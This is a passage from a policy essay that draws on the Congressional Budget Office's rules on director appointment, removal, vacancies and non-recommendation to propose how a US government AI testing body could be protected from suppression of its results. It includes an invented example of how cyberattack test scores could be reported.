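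By early November, no news outlet had reported another vote on the bill. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House and Senate controlled by Democrats.

A statute would make the office harder to abolish quietly. The provisions Roll Call described cover its name, money and staff, and Foster's case suggests that those are not enough. He had a statute too, and it even mentioned his independence. If the final law doesn't specify who may release a test result, officials in the Commerce Department or the White House could keep making that decision, as they have since June.

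### Three places to put a testing body

A testing body could sit in Congress, inside a department as CAISI does, or in an independent agency, which is outside the cabinet departments and has leaders the president is not supposed to dismiss at will. How far Congress may protect those leaders from dismissal is a disputed constitutional question, so the third column below is the least certain. The last four rows cover ways of suppressing a finding.

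| | In Congress | Inside a department | Independent agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over releases | Can report but not block | Can block, if Congress passes a law | Can block, if Congress passes a law |
| Access to government secrets | Weak, since departments can leave requests unanswered | Strong, if its superiors allow it | Fair, but other agencies must agree to share |
| Who could replace the head | Congress | The president or the secretary | The president, as far as courts permit |
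| Who could cut the budget | Congress | Congress, the president's budget request and the department | Congress and the president's budget request |
| Who could withhold models | Companies | Companies, unless a law compels them | Companies, unless a law compels them |
| Who could block a report | Congressional leaders, by pressing the director | The department or the White House | Its own leaders, and the White House if it can dismiss them |

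A finished report is safest in Congress, but a testing office there may have trouble getting models to test. CBO analysts could estimate the cost of the Iran war without the Pentagon's help, though they had to leave out the damaged bases. Testers cannot determine what an unreleased model can do without access to it, and a developer worried about leaks may prefer to give its model to a security agency than to an office serving 535 members of Congress. A congressional office could always test models that the public can buy. Its findings would be candid, but they would arrive after any harm from the release had begun.

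CAISI, which sits inside a department, sees models before release and works alongside people who hold classified information about threats, but its superiors can withhold its findings. An independent agency might have the same access and be free to publish, as long as the president respected its independence. If he did not, it would be much like an office inside a department.

The most useful feature of the CBO to copy may therefore be that it reports to Congress. Congress could leave the testing in the executive branch and require the testers to send each result to the chairs and senior minority members of named committees on the day the secretary receives it. The inspector general's finding about Foster shows that the law would have to expressly authorize the testers to send results themselves, without anyone's approval.

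An administration would probably resist. In 2004 lawyers for the Justice Department and the health department argued that Congress could not limit the president's control over what his subordinates tell it. GAO answered that a president may decide who speaks for his administration and who recommends new laws, but that Foster's estimates were neither policy positions nor recommendations. GAO's argument should also apply to a testing body, because a test score is closer to an actuary's estimate than to a policy position.

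It would work less well for AI testing in two respects. GAO conceded that forcing the disclosure of classified information could raise a real constitutional problem, and officials could classify much of what AI testers learn about cyberattacks or weapons. GAO also noted that Congress's claim to information is strongest when it is considering a specific bill, as it was with Medicare, and most tests of AI models will not relate to a bill. A careful drafter would require testers to split every report into two parts and keep secret material out of the part with the score and a short explanation, so that an official who withheld the method could not also withhold the result.

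## Choosing, keeping and removing the director

A law requiring a testing body to send every result to Congress achieves little if the head of that body softens the results first. The head is more likely to do so if they owe the job to someone the results would hurt, or if they could be fired for publishing them. Congress chooses and removes the CBO's director without the president's involvement.

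### The appointment rules

Under section 601(a) of title 2 of the U.S. Code, the House and Senate Budget Committees make recommendations for the post of director. The Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore, by custom the longest-serving senator of the majority party, then appoint the director jointly. They must choose "without regard to political affiliation and solely on the basis of his fitness".

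The term lasts four years, and the two leaders can renew it any number of times. It always ends on 3 January of the year before a presidential election, when the Congress elected in the midterms normally takes office, so the winners of each midterm election get to choose the next director. If a director leaves early, the replacement serves only the rest of the term. A director whose term has expired may stay until a successor arrives.

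Either chamber can remove the director by resolution, and the statute doesn't require a reason.

In practice, the chairs of the two Budget Committees choose the director and send their choice to the leaders by letter. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service, relying on press reports, described an informal custom in which the committees take turns recommending a candidate, whom the leaders accept. Swagel's first appointment fits that description. Roll Call's *Swagel officially chosen for CBO director, replacing Hall* (2019) reported that the committee chairs, Republican Senator Michael Enzi and Democratic Representative John Yarmuth, announced it. The president pro tempore, Chuck Grassley, later signed it, according to River Cities' Reader's *Senate President Pro Tempore Charles "Chuck" Grassley signs official appointment* (2019).

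The table lists all ten directors. They don't serve as members of a party, so the third column shows which party's administrations or lawmakers each had previously worked for. The fourth column shows who controlled Congress when each first took office.

| Director | In office | Earlier political work | House / Senate | How the director left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Rivlin | Feb 1975 – Aug 1983 | Democratic | D / D | Stayed eight months past her second term, until a successor arrived |
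| Rudolph Penner | Sept 1983 – Apr 1987 | Republican | D / R | Left four months after his term ended, with no successor |
| Robert Reischauer | Mar 1989 – Feb 1995 | None, but had been Rivlin's deputy at the CBO | D / D | Replaced after his second term, under new Republican majorities |
| June O'Neill | Mar 1995 – Jan 1999 | None listed; ties to a conservative think tank | R / R | Did not seek a second term |
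| Dan Crippen | Feb 1999 – Jan 2003 | Republican | R / R | Term ended |
| Douglas Holtz-Eakin | Feb 2003 – Dec 2005 | Republican | R / R | Resigned a year early |
| Peter Orszag | Jan 2007 – Nov 2008 | Democratic | D / D | Resigned two years early and became President Obama's budget director |
| Douglas Elmendorf | Jan 2009 – Mar 2015 | Democratic | D / D | Republican majorities did not reappoint him |
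| Keith Hall | Apr 2015 – June 2019 | Republican | R / R | Stayed five months past his term, until a successor arrived |
| Phillip Swagel | June 2019 – | Republican | D / R | Has announced that he will retire in January 2027 |

Congress has considered party when choosing directors. Eight of the ten directors were first appointed when one party controlled both chambers, and none of the eight had worked for the other party. A divided Congress first appointed the other two, Penner and Swagel. Both had served in Republican administrations, and Republicans controlled the Senate each time. The CBO's reputation for neutrality therefore can't come from a neutral method of selection.

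Committee chairs usually picked a respected economist from their own side whom the other party could accept, though without much enthusiasm. Before their appointments, Holtz-Eakin, O'Neill and Swagel held university posts, and Hall had run the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official jobs figures.

### Late appointments and acting directors

Both chambers' leaders have to agree on a director, and the law sets no deadline. Seven months passed between the Budget Act of July 1974 and Rivlin's appointment. In 1983 her successor, Penner, took office about eight months after his term formally began. The longest delay came after Penner left in April 1987. Reischauer did not take over until March 1989, more than two years into a four-year term.

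Delays have continued. Swagel's first term expired on 3 January 2023, but congressional leaders did not reappoint him until 27 July. He kept working in the meantime.

When the director's post is vacant, the deputy director automatically becomes acting director. The director appoints the deputy, so neither the president nor a committee chair can choose the acting director. Between 1975 and 2019, five officials served as acting director for a total of about three years. Edward Gramlich and then James Blum ran the office for nearly two of those years, between Penner's and Reischauer's terms. Donald Marron ran it for just over a year after Holtz-Eakin resigned.

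This arrangement also makes removing a director less tempting. If a House majority dismissed a director over an estimate it disliked, the deputy whom that director chose would take over until the Speaker and the president pro tempore agreed on someone else. That could take years if the other party held the Senate. Even a quick replacement would serve only until the original term expired. The House would suffer political damage from a public dismissal and would probably get the same estimate from the same analysts.

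Neither chamber has removed a director. Swagel was still in office in November 2026, ten months after the resolution against him. A director is least protected when one party controls both chambers, because that party can remove the director and install a successor within days.

### Elmendorf's departure in 2015

A majority that wants a new director can also wait for the term to end. Elmendorf took over from Orszag in January 2009, halfway through Orszag's term, under a Democratic Congress. In January 2011 a Republican House and a Democratic Senate gave him a full term. When it expired in January 2015, Republicans had won the Senate as well. They did not reappoint him, and he stayed on for three months until Hall replaced him.

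Some conservatives thought this was a mistake. Gregory Mankiw, who had been President George W. Bush's chief economic adviser, publicly urged Republicans to keep Elmendorf. Many Republicans, though, wanted a director more sympathetic to dynamic scoring. A new majority may fairly prefer an economist who shares its view of method, but a majority that really wanted more favorable estimates would give the same reason. The statute doesn't require the chairs to explain why they let a director go, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive prevailed.

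Elmendorf's case fits a pattern. Penner's term ended in 1987, just as Democrats took control of both chambers, and Reischauer's second term ended in 1995, just as Republicans did. Neither served another term, though Penner may not have wanted one. All four reappointments so far went to directors whose original backers still held at least one chamber. A director who hopes for another term therefore has reason to stay on good terms with both parties, which may encourage fairness but could also encourage caution in the months before the term ends.

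### Whether directors have pleased their backers

Defenders of the CBO often argue that its directors end up annoying the party that chose them. The record supports this for at least four of the eight directors appointed by a single party. Rivlin, chosen by a Democratic Congress, challenged President Carter's energy policy. Reischauer and Elmendorf published unwelcome findings on Democratic health plans. A Republican Congress chose Hall to replace Elmendorf, and in 2017 his office estimated that Republican health bills would leave millions more people without insurance.

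O'Neill may be a fifth. An October 1998 headline cited by the Congressional Research Service reported that she was giving up a second term "amid criticism". Republicans had chosen her and still controlled both chambers, but the headline doesn't show who was criticising her.

These cases are weaker evidence of impartiality than they seem, because people remember an estimate that started a fight but would be unlikely to notice one that quietly favoured the majority. Career analysts also did most of the work behind each finding. The cases show that these directors released unwelcome numbers, but not that they treated both parties equally. Still, a head who reliably releases results would give the designers of a testing body most of what they need.

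Orszag left the CBO in the middle of his term as director to join a Democratic president's cabinet. Even if he never shaded an estimate, his move shows that a director might have the next job in mind, an incentive the statute doesn't address. The temptation would be greater at a testing body, because the companies whose models it tests can pay its head far more than the government does.

### The vacancy of January 2027

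Swagel's second term ends on 3 January 2027, according to the House Budget Committee's *Phillip Swagel Reappointed as Director of Congressional Budget Office* (2023). His reappointment reflects well on the system. Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker, and Patty Murray, the Democratic president pro tempore, reappointed him on the joint recommendation of a Republican and a Democratic committee chair. The Democratic chair, Sheldon Whitehouse, called Swagel "a fair arbiter when scoring bills". Brendan Boyle, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, called him "a trusted steward of CBO" in the House Budget Committee Democrats' *Boyle Congratulates Dr. Phillip Swagel on Reappointment* (2023).

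In the week of 16 November 2026, Swagel announced that he would retire in January, when his term ends, according to *The Topline* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's newsletter on government spending. Democrats will then control both chambers. Steptoe expects Boyle and Senator Tim Kaine, as the incoming Budget Committee chairs, to vet candidates and recommend one.

No successor had been appointed by early December. If Swagel leaves before one arrives, his deputy takes over. A full term for the new director would run until January 2031, past the 2028 presidential election.

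For the first time since 2009, Democrats will choose a director without needing a Republican's signature. If they follow past practice, they will pick an economist who has worked for Democrats, and Republicans will have some reason to distrust the first estimate that hurts them. Boyle and Kaine could reduce that distrust by consulting the senior Republicans on their committees, though the law does not require it.

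### The contested nomination at GAO

GAO has a much more elaborate procedure for choosing its head, and in November 2026 it broke down. The president nominates the comptroller general, who needs the Senate's approval and serves a single 15-year term. Under a 1980 law, when the post falls vacant, a commission of ten congressional leaders and committee heads from both parties must recommend at least three people to the president. The law does not require him to pick one of them.

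*Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) recounts how the commission worked in the past. In 1981 it met and agreed on eight names, and President Reagan chose Charles Bowsher from them. After Bowsher's term ended in 1996, the members interviewed candidates and deliberated for months without agreeing. Republicans and Democrats sent President Clinton separate lists, and he had a list of his own. David Walker was on all three and got the job more than two years after Bowsher left.

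Walker resigned in March 2008 and made Gene Dodaro acting comptroller general. The commission interviewed candidates (about 20 by Krawzak's count, 13 by another) and again produced separate party lists. The Senate confirmed Dodaro in 2010 by unanimous consent. The commission agreed on a list in only one of its three attempts. Both parties still accepted each comptroller general, because members had met the candidates and each president chose someone the other party could support.

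Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown became acting head. The commission did not meet. On 11 November 2026, a week after Republicans lost control of both chambers, staff of the Senate committee that handles the nomination emailed some Democratic offices to ask for names by eight the next morning. President Trump nominated Eric Ueland on 16 November.

Ueland is a deputy director of OMB and spent much of his career as a Republican aide in the Senate. That background would not have disqualified him at the CBO, where Crippen became director after advising both a president and a Senate leader. But GAO is in a legal dispute with OMB. GAO's lawyers have repeatedly found that the administration broke the law by withholding money that Congress had approved. The comptroller general can sue over such violations, and a 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested that perhaps nobody else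 can (Rosenberg 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). GAO's acting head has not sued.

If the Senate confirms him, Ueland will decide whether GAO sues OMB, where he now works. At his hearing on 19 November he told senators that he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody", and that he had spoken to his boss, OMB Director Russell Vought, about the nomination only long enough to say he wanted the job. Vought has said that GAO "shouldn't exist", according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*.

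The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, defended the shortcut by noting that the two parties had submitted separate lists the last time, but those lists came after more than a year of joint interviews. WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* reported that another Republican, James Lankford, supported Ueland and thought the White House had followed the letter of the law, but he was unsure whether it had followed the spirit.

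The committee approved Ueland by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against. The day before, 540 former GAO employees had argued in a letter to the committee's leaders that if one party regards GAO's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss" (quoted in FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). Even if Ueland ran GAO fairly and suppressed no findings, Democrats could discount a report that favoured the administration because of how he got the job.

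Ueland's confirmation was still uncertain in early December. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, was keeping him out of a group of nominees the Senate planned to approve in a single vote (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*). If the nomination fails, a Democratic Senate will consider the next one. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, has promised a "bipartisan process" (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*).

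If Ueland takes office this winter, his term will run until the winter of 2041–42. Short of impeachment, Congress could remove him only by a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. This protection would let a good comptroller general defy Congress, but it would also make it very hard to replace a bad one before the term ends. The joint resolution rule is probably why Bobby Kogan, a budget analyst at a liberal think tank, said in Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* that Democrats could remove Ueland in 2029 if they controlled the White House and both chambers.

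### What a president can do to an unprotected official

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and cut its figures for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. Within hours President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, claiming without giving evidence that the numbers had been rigged. The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer by 86 votes to 8 in January 2024 for a four-year term, but the law allowed the president to remove her before it ended.

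This is the clearest recent case of an American official losing a job over a number. Collin Burns's removal from CAISSI, by contrast, had no known connection to a finding. The dismissal would have been much harder at the CBO, where the president would have had to persuade a majority of one chamber of Congress to vote for it publicly.

The bureau continued to report bad news after the dismissal. Five weeks later, under the deputy commissioner, it reported that employers had added only 22,000 jobs in August. Career staff compile the figures by a fixed method and release them on dates announced long in advance, so replacing the commissioner does not easily change them. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau, but the White House withdrew the nomination in September. A hostile commissioner with several years to revise the methods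 could have done more damage than a short vacancy.

Congress has often tried to prevent such dismissals with laws that let a president remove an official only for misconduct or neglect. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Trump challenged the protection in March 2025 by dismissing Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the commission, without accusing her of misconduct or neglect. A district judge ordered the government to reinstate her. In September the Supreme Court let the president keep her out of office while it considered the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, and asked both sides to argue whether the 1935 decision should stand. Three justices dissented. At the oral argument in December, most of the conservative justices seemed ready to side with the president.

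The September order alone should make drafters cautious about relying on this kind of protection. A lawsuit over a dismissal can take more than a year, and even an official who eventually won could not protect a report due the month after the dismissal while out of office.

In an earlier case in May 2025, the Court reasoned that a president may generally dismiss officers who exercise executive power on his behalf. Lawyers for a testing body could argue that an office that only measures and publishes does not exercise that power. The argument is plausible but untested, and a president who disagreed could dismiss the head and defend the decision in court afterward.

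The CBO's position is more secure because the president neither appoints nor removes its director, and the director enforces no law. Being in the legislative branch does not provide that security by itself. In May 2025 Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, a post the president fills with Senate approval.

### Choosing the head of a testing body

If Congress created its own testing office, it could copy section 601(a) almost word for word. It would help to also give the senior minority members of the relevant committees a formal role in the recommendation. Requiring publication of their view of the candidate would be safer than requiring their agreement, which would let the minority block any candidate. The CBO's history of delays suggests that it sometimes would. Publishing the minority's view would cause no delay, and a party that had endorsed the appointment would find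 it awkward to call the head biased later.

Congress can't appoint the head of a body inside the executive branch, such as CAISI. It could set up a bipartisan commission to recommend candidates, as it did for GAO, but a president could ignore the recommendations. The Senate could enforce them through its own rules by allowing a point of order against any nominee not on the commission's list, as it does against bills that exceed a spending limit. A majority could still vote to set the objection aside, but senators would have to do so on the record.

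A single term of six or seven years looks better than either existing model. The CBO's renewable four-year term gives a director reason to think about the next committee chairs, while GAO's 15-year term makes each vacancy worth fighting over. AI also changes so fast that an expert chosen in 2027 might be badly out of date by 2042. The term should end in a year without a federal election, so that neither a new majority nor a departing one can treat the post as a prize. A six-year term starting in an odd-numbered year would always meet that condition, but a seven-year term would meet it only every other time. The law should also bar the head, for a year or two after leaving, from working for any company the body has tested. Some good candidates will refuse the job on those terms, so the length of the ban should take that into account.

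A congressional office could improve on the CBO by requiring both chambers to agree before removing the director. For an executive body, drafters should assume that the president can dismiss the head, and should focus on making any dismissal public. Even that is difficult. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, one of the internal watchdogs in federal departments, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

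The September 2025 jobs figures suggest a stronger protection. If the law sets a publication date for each test result and makes career staff responsible for releasing it, a president gains less by firing the director the week before publication.

The rule for vacancies is the easiest part of the CBO to copy. The head should name a deputy on taking office, and the deputy should take over automatically if the post becomes vacant. CAISSI has had only a part-time acting head since July 2026. For an executive body whose head needs Senate approval, the statute would have to say expressly that the deputy takes over ahead of anyone else, because the general law on vacancies often lets a president choose another official as the temporary head. The deputy should have all the head's powers, including the power to release results, because the leaders who make the permanent appointment may take two years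 to agree on a name.

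## The rule against policy recommendations

The Budget Act set out how Congress would appoint the CBO's director but left open much of what the director's reports could contain. Alice Rivlin, the first director, decided that the reports would lay out choices for Congress and never recommend one. In the Miller Center's *Interview with Alice Rivlin* (2014), recorded in 2002, she called this the most important decision she made at the CBO. The head of an AI testing body will also have to decide whether to make recommendations the first time testers find something alarming in a model that a company wants to sell.

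### Where the rule came from

The Act came close to inviting opinions by calling for an annual report on "national budget priorities" and other ways of dividing up the money. The House and Senate disagreed about how far the office should go beyond supplying budget figures, which helped delay Rivlin's appointment. The Senate wanted it to analyze policy as well, and the Senate won. That made a rule against recommendations more necessary, because an office that compares several ways to reform welfare could easily go on to say which is best.

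The written instruction came from the House and Senate negotiators on a spending bill that included the CBO's first appropriation. In conference report No. 94-718, they directed the office not to take a position on any policy issue. The copy in the Ford Library (1975) is dated 12 December. The Congressional Budget Office's 1990 profile quotes the negotiators' reasoning: "In the Legislative Branch, debate over public policy must be conducted by elected officials."

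Later accounts credit Rivlin with the rule. Swagel (2025) wrote in *Celebrating 50 Years of Congressional Budget Office* that she insisted on it from the start. That may well be right, but the dated statements on the CBO's page about her don't prove it. A memo from May 1975 is about plain writing. Her memo asking for work "free of any partisan tinge" dates from 5 January 1976, about three weeks after the conference report. She testified in May 1976 that the office took no position for or against spending and tax proposals.

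Both sides wanted the rule, which matters more than the order of events. The appropriations committees were already wary of how much policy analysis the office planned, and the rule gave them some assurance about the analysts they had agreed to fund. It also gave Rivlin a reason to refuse anyone who wanted her support. According to Government Executive's *How the Congressional Budget Office Won Over Lawmakers* (2015), she said at the CBO's 40th anniversary that the rule had let her and her successors defend the office against angry lawmakers and a sceptical press.

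### What analysts may write

The CBO says it makes no policy recommendations because policy choices involve value judgments that it should not make. An analyst may write that raising the retirement age would save a certain sum and be hardest on people with physically demanding jobs, but not that Congress should raise the age or that the savings justify the hardship.

The rule still allows the CBO to do a lot of work that shapes policy. In 1980 the House Budget Committee asked the office for a volume listing ways to reduce the deficit and how much each would save. It proved so popular that the CBO made it part of its annual report two years later, and by 1990 it was the office's most widely distributed publication. Members of Congress and outside groups took proposals from it. In December 2008, before the debate on President Obama's health law, the office published a similar volume on health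 care.

Even a list of options can look like a judgment on a policy. Asked at the anniversary event to recall a mistake, June O'Neill, who directed the CBO in the 1990s, chose an estimate for the missile defence programme that President Reagan had started. Her analysts had no specific bill to score, so they gave low, middle and high options. Opponents seized on the high number, and Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained that the CBO had killed the programme.

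Analysts may also give technical advice, especially about budgeting itself. The office has recommended that Congress plan several years at a time and keep Social Security in the same budget as everything else. It also recommended a change in how the budget treats loans. If the government lends $100 million and expects to lose $10 million, a cash-basis budget shows a cost of $100 million in the first year. The CBO wanted the budget to show the expected loss instead. The 1990 profile says that such matters can be controversial but that people usually regard the advice as politically neutral. That is a little generous, since showing the expected loss makes a loan programme look much cheaper than a grant programme of the same size.

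The CBO comes closest to breaking the rule when it warns about debt. Joyce told Congress in 2021 that the office had given such warnings throughout its history. Federal debt had risen from 31 percent of the economy in 2001 to 100 percent in 2020. The CBO describes the likely effects of growing debt without urging Congress to cut spending or raise taxes, but few readers could miss the implication. At an event recorded in Brookings' *The Congressional Budget Office at 40* (2015), Susan Tanaka of the Peterson Foundation, which campaigns about long-term debt, said her organisation was pleased that the CBO tended to agree with it.

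Joyce thought it could be "quite dangerous" for the CBO to go further and press lawmakers to act. He contrasted the CBO with Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which assesses whether the government is on course to meet its stated fiscal aims.

### Rivlin's press conferences

Rivlin kept recommendations out of her reports, but she sought press coverage. The Budget Act required the CBO to let the public see its estimates. She went well beyond that by sending reports to journalists, holding briefings, giving interviews and making speeches. She sometimes held press conferences and appeared on national network news.

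According to Joyce, members of Congress complained that she took positions too publicly. Joyce says that she lowered her profile later in her tenure and that her successors have mostly stayed out of public view. Several of them built relationships with journalists off the record instead.

The early publicity was probably worth the trouble. According to the 1990 profile, it was an important part of how the CBO gained an identity separate from the Budget Committees. Rudolph Penner, who followed Rivlin, recalled that the office had no one to back up its opinions when it disagreed with the Reagan administration, so he sought support from the press and academics. An office that nobody outside Congress had heard of would have been easier to punish. But interviewers ask a director on television what Congress should do, and even a careful answer can sound like a policy position.

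By 1990 the office had compromised by coordinating the release of each report with the committee that had requested it and trying to deliver copies to all interested parties at once. Committee chairs could then prepare a response before reporters called. A testing body could give companies and lawmakers the same short notice, as long as the publication date didn't depend on their reaction.

### Rules for the staff

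Few people will trust a report, even one without recommendations, if the analyst who wrote it also campaigned for the bill. Rivlin therefore had to keep politics out of hiring too. When members of Congress sent her constituents' résumés, she wrote back to thank them, but she hired such a candidate only two or three times, when the person was exceptionally qualified. Edmund Muskie, the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, and Henry Bellmon, its senior Republican, told colleagues that the office would hire on merit. The Senate's record of a 1975 hearing includes CBO staff résumés, so members could check whom she had chosen. When Penner took over, he rejected advice to fire the existing staff the way a newly elected member of Congress might.

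The director still appoints everyone else solely on professional competence, according to CBO's *organization and staffing*. In practice, that includes whether others would see a candidate as impartial. CBO's *our transparency and objectivity*, a web page from the early 2010s, explains that someone working for an advocacy group might not get a job analysing the policies that group promotes. A few years of objective work elsewhere would usually remove the objection. The candidate's own opinions are irrelevant. Managers apply a stricter standard to senior posts.

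Current employees could attend rallies, telephone voters and stuff envelopes, provided that nothing identified them with the CBO. They could also donate to campaigns up to the amount at which federal law made a donation public, then $200. (The Daily Caller News Foundation quoted President Trump's press secretary calling the office partisan because of its employees' donations, so these limits don't prevent the accusation.)

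The financial rules were stricter. Employees had to tell their managers about any interest, whatever its value, that they or their family held in an organisation affected by their work, apart from diversified funds. The manager could then reassign the work, have somebody else review it, or require the employee to sell the interest. Publicly traded holdings worth up to $15,000 in total across similar companies were exempt. Better-paid staff also filed disclosures with the Clerk of the House and could not accept fees for speeches.

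Under a formal policy adopted on 30 March 2015, the CBO requires its outside advisers, who comment on its forecasts and methods, to disclose political activity and significant financial interests. The public can see the forms, but Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for open government, found that readers had to visit the CBO's office and use a computer with no internet connection, and could not print or download anything.

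A testing body would need to change some of this. Many of the best candidates will come from AI companies and may still own shares in them. The CBO's $15,000 exemption would not cover shares in a private company, and shouldn't, because they are hard to value and one good test result could move their price. The CBO's treatment of past jobs would work well at a testing body. Under CBO-style rules, officials worried about Collin Burns's past at Anthropic would have asked how recently he had left and what he still owned, and might have kept him away from tests of Anthropic's models. It would be inconvenient to have a head of office who can't take part in tests of a leading developer, but the problem would be known and limited.

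### Why recommendations invite charges of bias

When the CBO estimates that a bill will cost $26 billion, a sponsor who dislikes the number has to dispute the evidence. If analysts also advised Congress to reject the bill, the sponsor could ignore the evidence and say that the analysts had always opposed the policy. Recommendations would also raise doubts about later estimates. If the CBO had recommended one health plan and then had to estimate the cost of a rival plan, the rival's supporters would reasonably wonder whether the office wanted to be proved right.

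The rule also protects the director in private. Rivlin found that working for "intensely partisan people" on both sides gave her an advantage, because she could tell each of them that the law required her to be nonpartisan. She later ran OMB, where she worked for one political boss, and found it much harder to say what the analysis showed.

However, other respected offices do make recommendations. GAO does so routinely, and California's Legislative Analyst, who does a job much like CBO's for the state legislature, regularly takes positions on policy. Both offices have long kept their standing, so recommendations don't always destroy credibility.

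The 1990 profile suggests that GAO's size and the long tenure of its head may protect it. In 1989 its budget was about 19 times the CBO's. Its subject matter probably helps too, because much of its advice concerns how a department should run a programme that Congress has already approved, which is less divisive than whether the programme should exist. The fight over Eric Ueland's nomination shows that GAO's protection has limits, though that fight is more about its legal rulings against the administration than its recommendations.

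The profile's explanation of why California differs is weaker. It says taking positions would be unacceptable at the CBO because the congressional budget process is intensely political, but state budgets are political too. California's example suggests that a legislature can get used to an adviser who takes positions, though it doesn't show that a new office could start that way.

So the rule looks more like a simple precaution for an office that is small, new or easy to punish than a requirement for credibility. An AI testing body would be all three, and CAISI already needs this protection far more than GAO does.

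### What to measure is also a choice

Critics of the CBO make the deeper objection that an office can favour some policies without recommending any, through what it decides to count. They point out that cost estimates give little room to benefits. When analysts estimate a benefit, such as the number of people a bill would insure, the figure has no effect under the budget rules, so members can set it aside more easily. Joyce conceded at the Brookings event that the critics were "clearly correct" about this. He thought the Affordable Care Act would have looked different if Congress had worried less about its federal cost.

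The number of years an estimate covers also matters. A programme that costs nothing for ten years and $50 billion a year after that has a ten-year score of zero. For a vaccination campaign that costs money now and saves it in 20 years, a ten-year score includes the cost but not the savings. On a page now archived, the CBO acknowledged that ten years was too short to show how the baby-boom generation's retirement would affect the budget. The office has published separate long-term reports since 1996.

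Joyce also sees a bias in the standard of proof. He argues that budget offices ask for stronger evidence than a policy's proponents would like, because many proponents hope to get benefits without paying for them. As a result, an office may credit an untested way of saving money on health care with no savings, even if it would work.

His main reply to the critics is that Congress should consider benefits, but the CBO is the wrong office to estimate them. The work would need many more staff, and benefits are even harder to price than costs. It would also bring the office close to making recommendations, because announcing that a bill would produce $40 billion in benefits for $26 billion in costs would more or less tell Congress to pass it. Brookings' *The Congressional Budget Office at middle age*, a summary of a paper by Joyce, adds that the focus on costs follows directly from the job Congress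 gave the office.

This reply shows that elected officials chose what to count before anyone knew which bills the choice would hurt. But a choice made in advance can still bias every estimate in the same direction. Joyce sensibly advises Congress to treat the score as one input, but that advice is hard to follow when a point of order depends on the score alone.

AI testers often make choices of this kind. CAISI has concentrated on cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a model that gives teenagers dangerous medical advice could pass every test. A test of how well a model breaks into networks also measures how useful it would be to the people who defend them, but a report on security risks will probably mention only the danger. If the testers choose the subjects themselves, any company can accuse them of choosing the ones its model does badly on. It would be safer for Congress or a minister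 to publish the list of subjects in advance and apply it to every model, leaving the testers to design the tests.

### One test result in three forms

Suppose that testers give a new model 40 simulated company networks to break into. The Commerce Department has already announced that a model needs extra safeguards before release if it can break into more than 10 of them. The model, the limit and the numbers are all invented. The testers could report the result in any of these forms:

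| Form | What the testers write | What a critic can attack |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The model broke into 14 of 40 networks without human help. It had eight hours and $300 of computing for each. | The design of the test |
| Comparison with someone else's threshold | The model broke into 14 of 40 networks. The department's limit is 10. | The design of the test, and how hard the testers pushed the model |
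| Call to withhold release | The company should not release this model until it adds safeguards. | All of the above, and the testers' judgement about everything else that bears on release |

If the company disputes the measurement, the argument will be about evidence. The company may say that real networks are better defended, or that few criminals would spend $300 on each attempt. The testers can respond by publishing their methods and running the test again. The weakness of reporting the result this way is that most readers won't know whether 14 is a lot.

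Comparing a test result with a limit shows whether a model has crossed it, but the answer depends more on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Suppose the limit is 10 break-ins. If the first attempt produced 9, and another week spent improving the prompts and tools raised the total to 11, the decision to spend that week would have put the company over the limit. The testers should therefore fix the amount of effort before they see any results. They also shouldn't set the limit, because if they do, reporting that a model has crossed it is close to making a recommendation. A company's own published limit would work well, because the company could hardly call it unfair, though it might later change it.

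A recommendation to withhold release would depend on things the testers never measured, such as how much the model helps defenders, whether a competitor already sells something equally capable, and how long the safeguards would take. The testers would have to guess, and critics would look for the weakest guess. If the government allowed the release and nothing went wrong, the testers would look alarmist, and the company could claim that the testers wanted its next model to fail. Once the testers had opposed one release, the public would also assume that they approved of any model they didn't oppose.

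Declaring a model safe is also a recommendation, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that a model is dangerous. If a model breaks into 14 networks during a test, it can clearly do so, but a test in which it breaks into none proves only that the testers could not get it to with the tools and time they had.

The British government took this view when it set up UK AISI in 2023. It said that the institute was not a regulator and that its evaluations would not designate any model as safe. No statute settles the question for CAISI. Its staff have mostly published measurements and comparisons, but their superiors have sometimes added a policy message. When CAISI reported in September 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that relying on foreign AI was dangerous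 and shortsighted. The measurements may have been sound, but his comment gave readers who distrusted him a reason to distrust them too. A CBO estimate reaches Congress in a letter from the director, without a cabinet secretary's comment.

Testers could also copy the CBO's volumes of options. They might report that the model broke into 14 networks when it had no safeguards, 6 when a filter screened its answers, and 2 when the company also checked who its customers were. They could add how many legitimate requests each safeguard blocked, so that officials could choose among the options. O'Neill's experience suggests that the company's opponents would quote only the 14, so the testers should put all three figures in the same sentence.

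The rule would also allow technical advice. If testers find a way round a model's safeguards, they should tell the company how to block it. They can do this without taking a position on whether the model should be sold, just as the CBO can give advice on loan accounting without taking a position on student loans.

### The danger of being ignored

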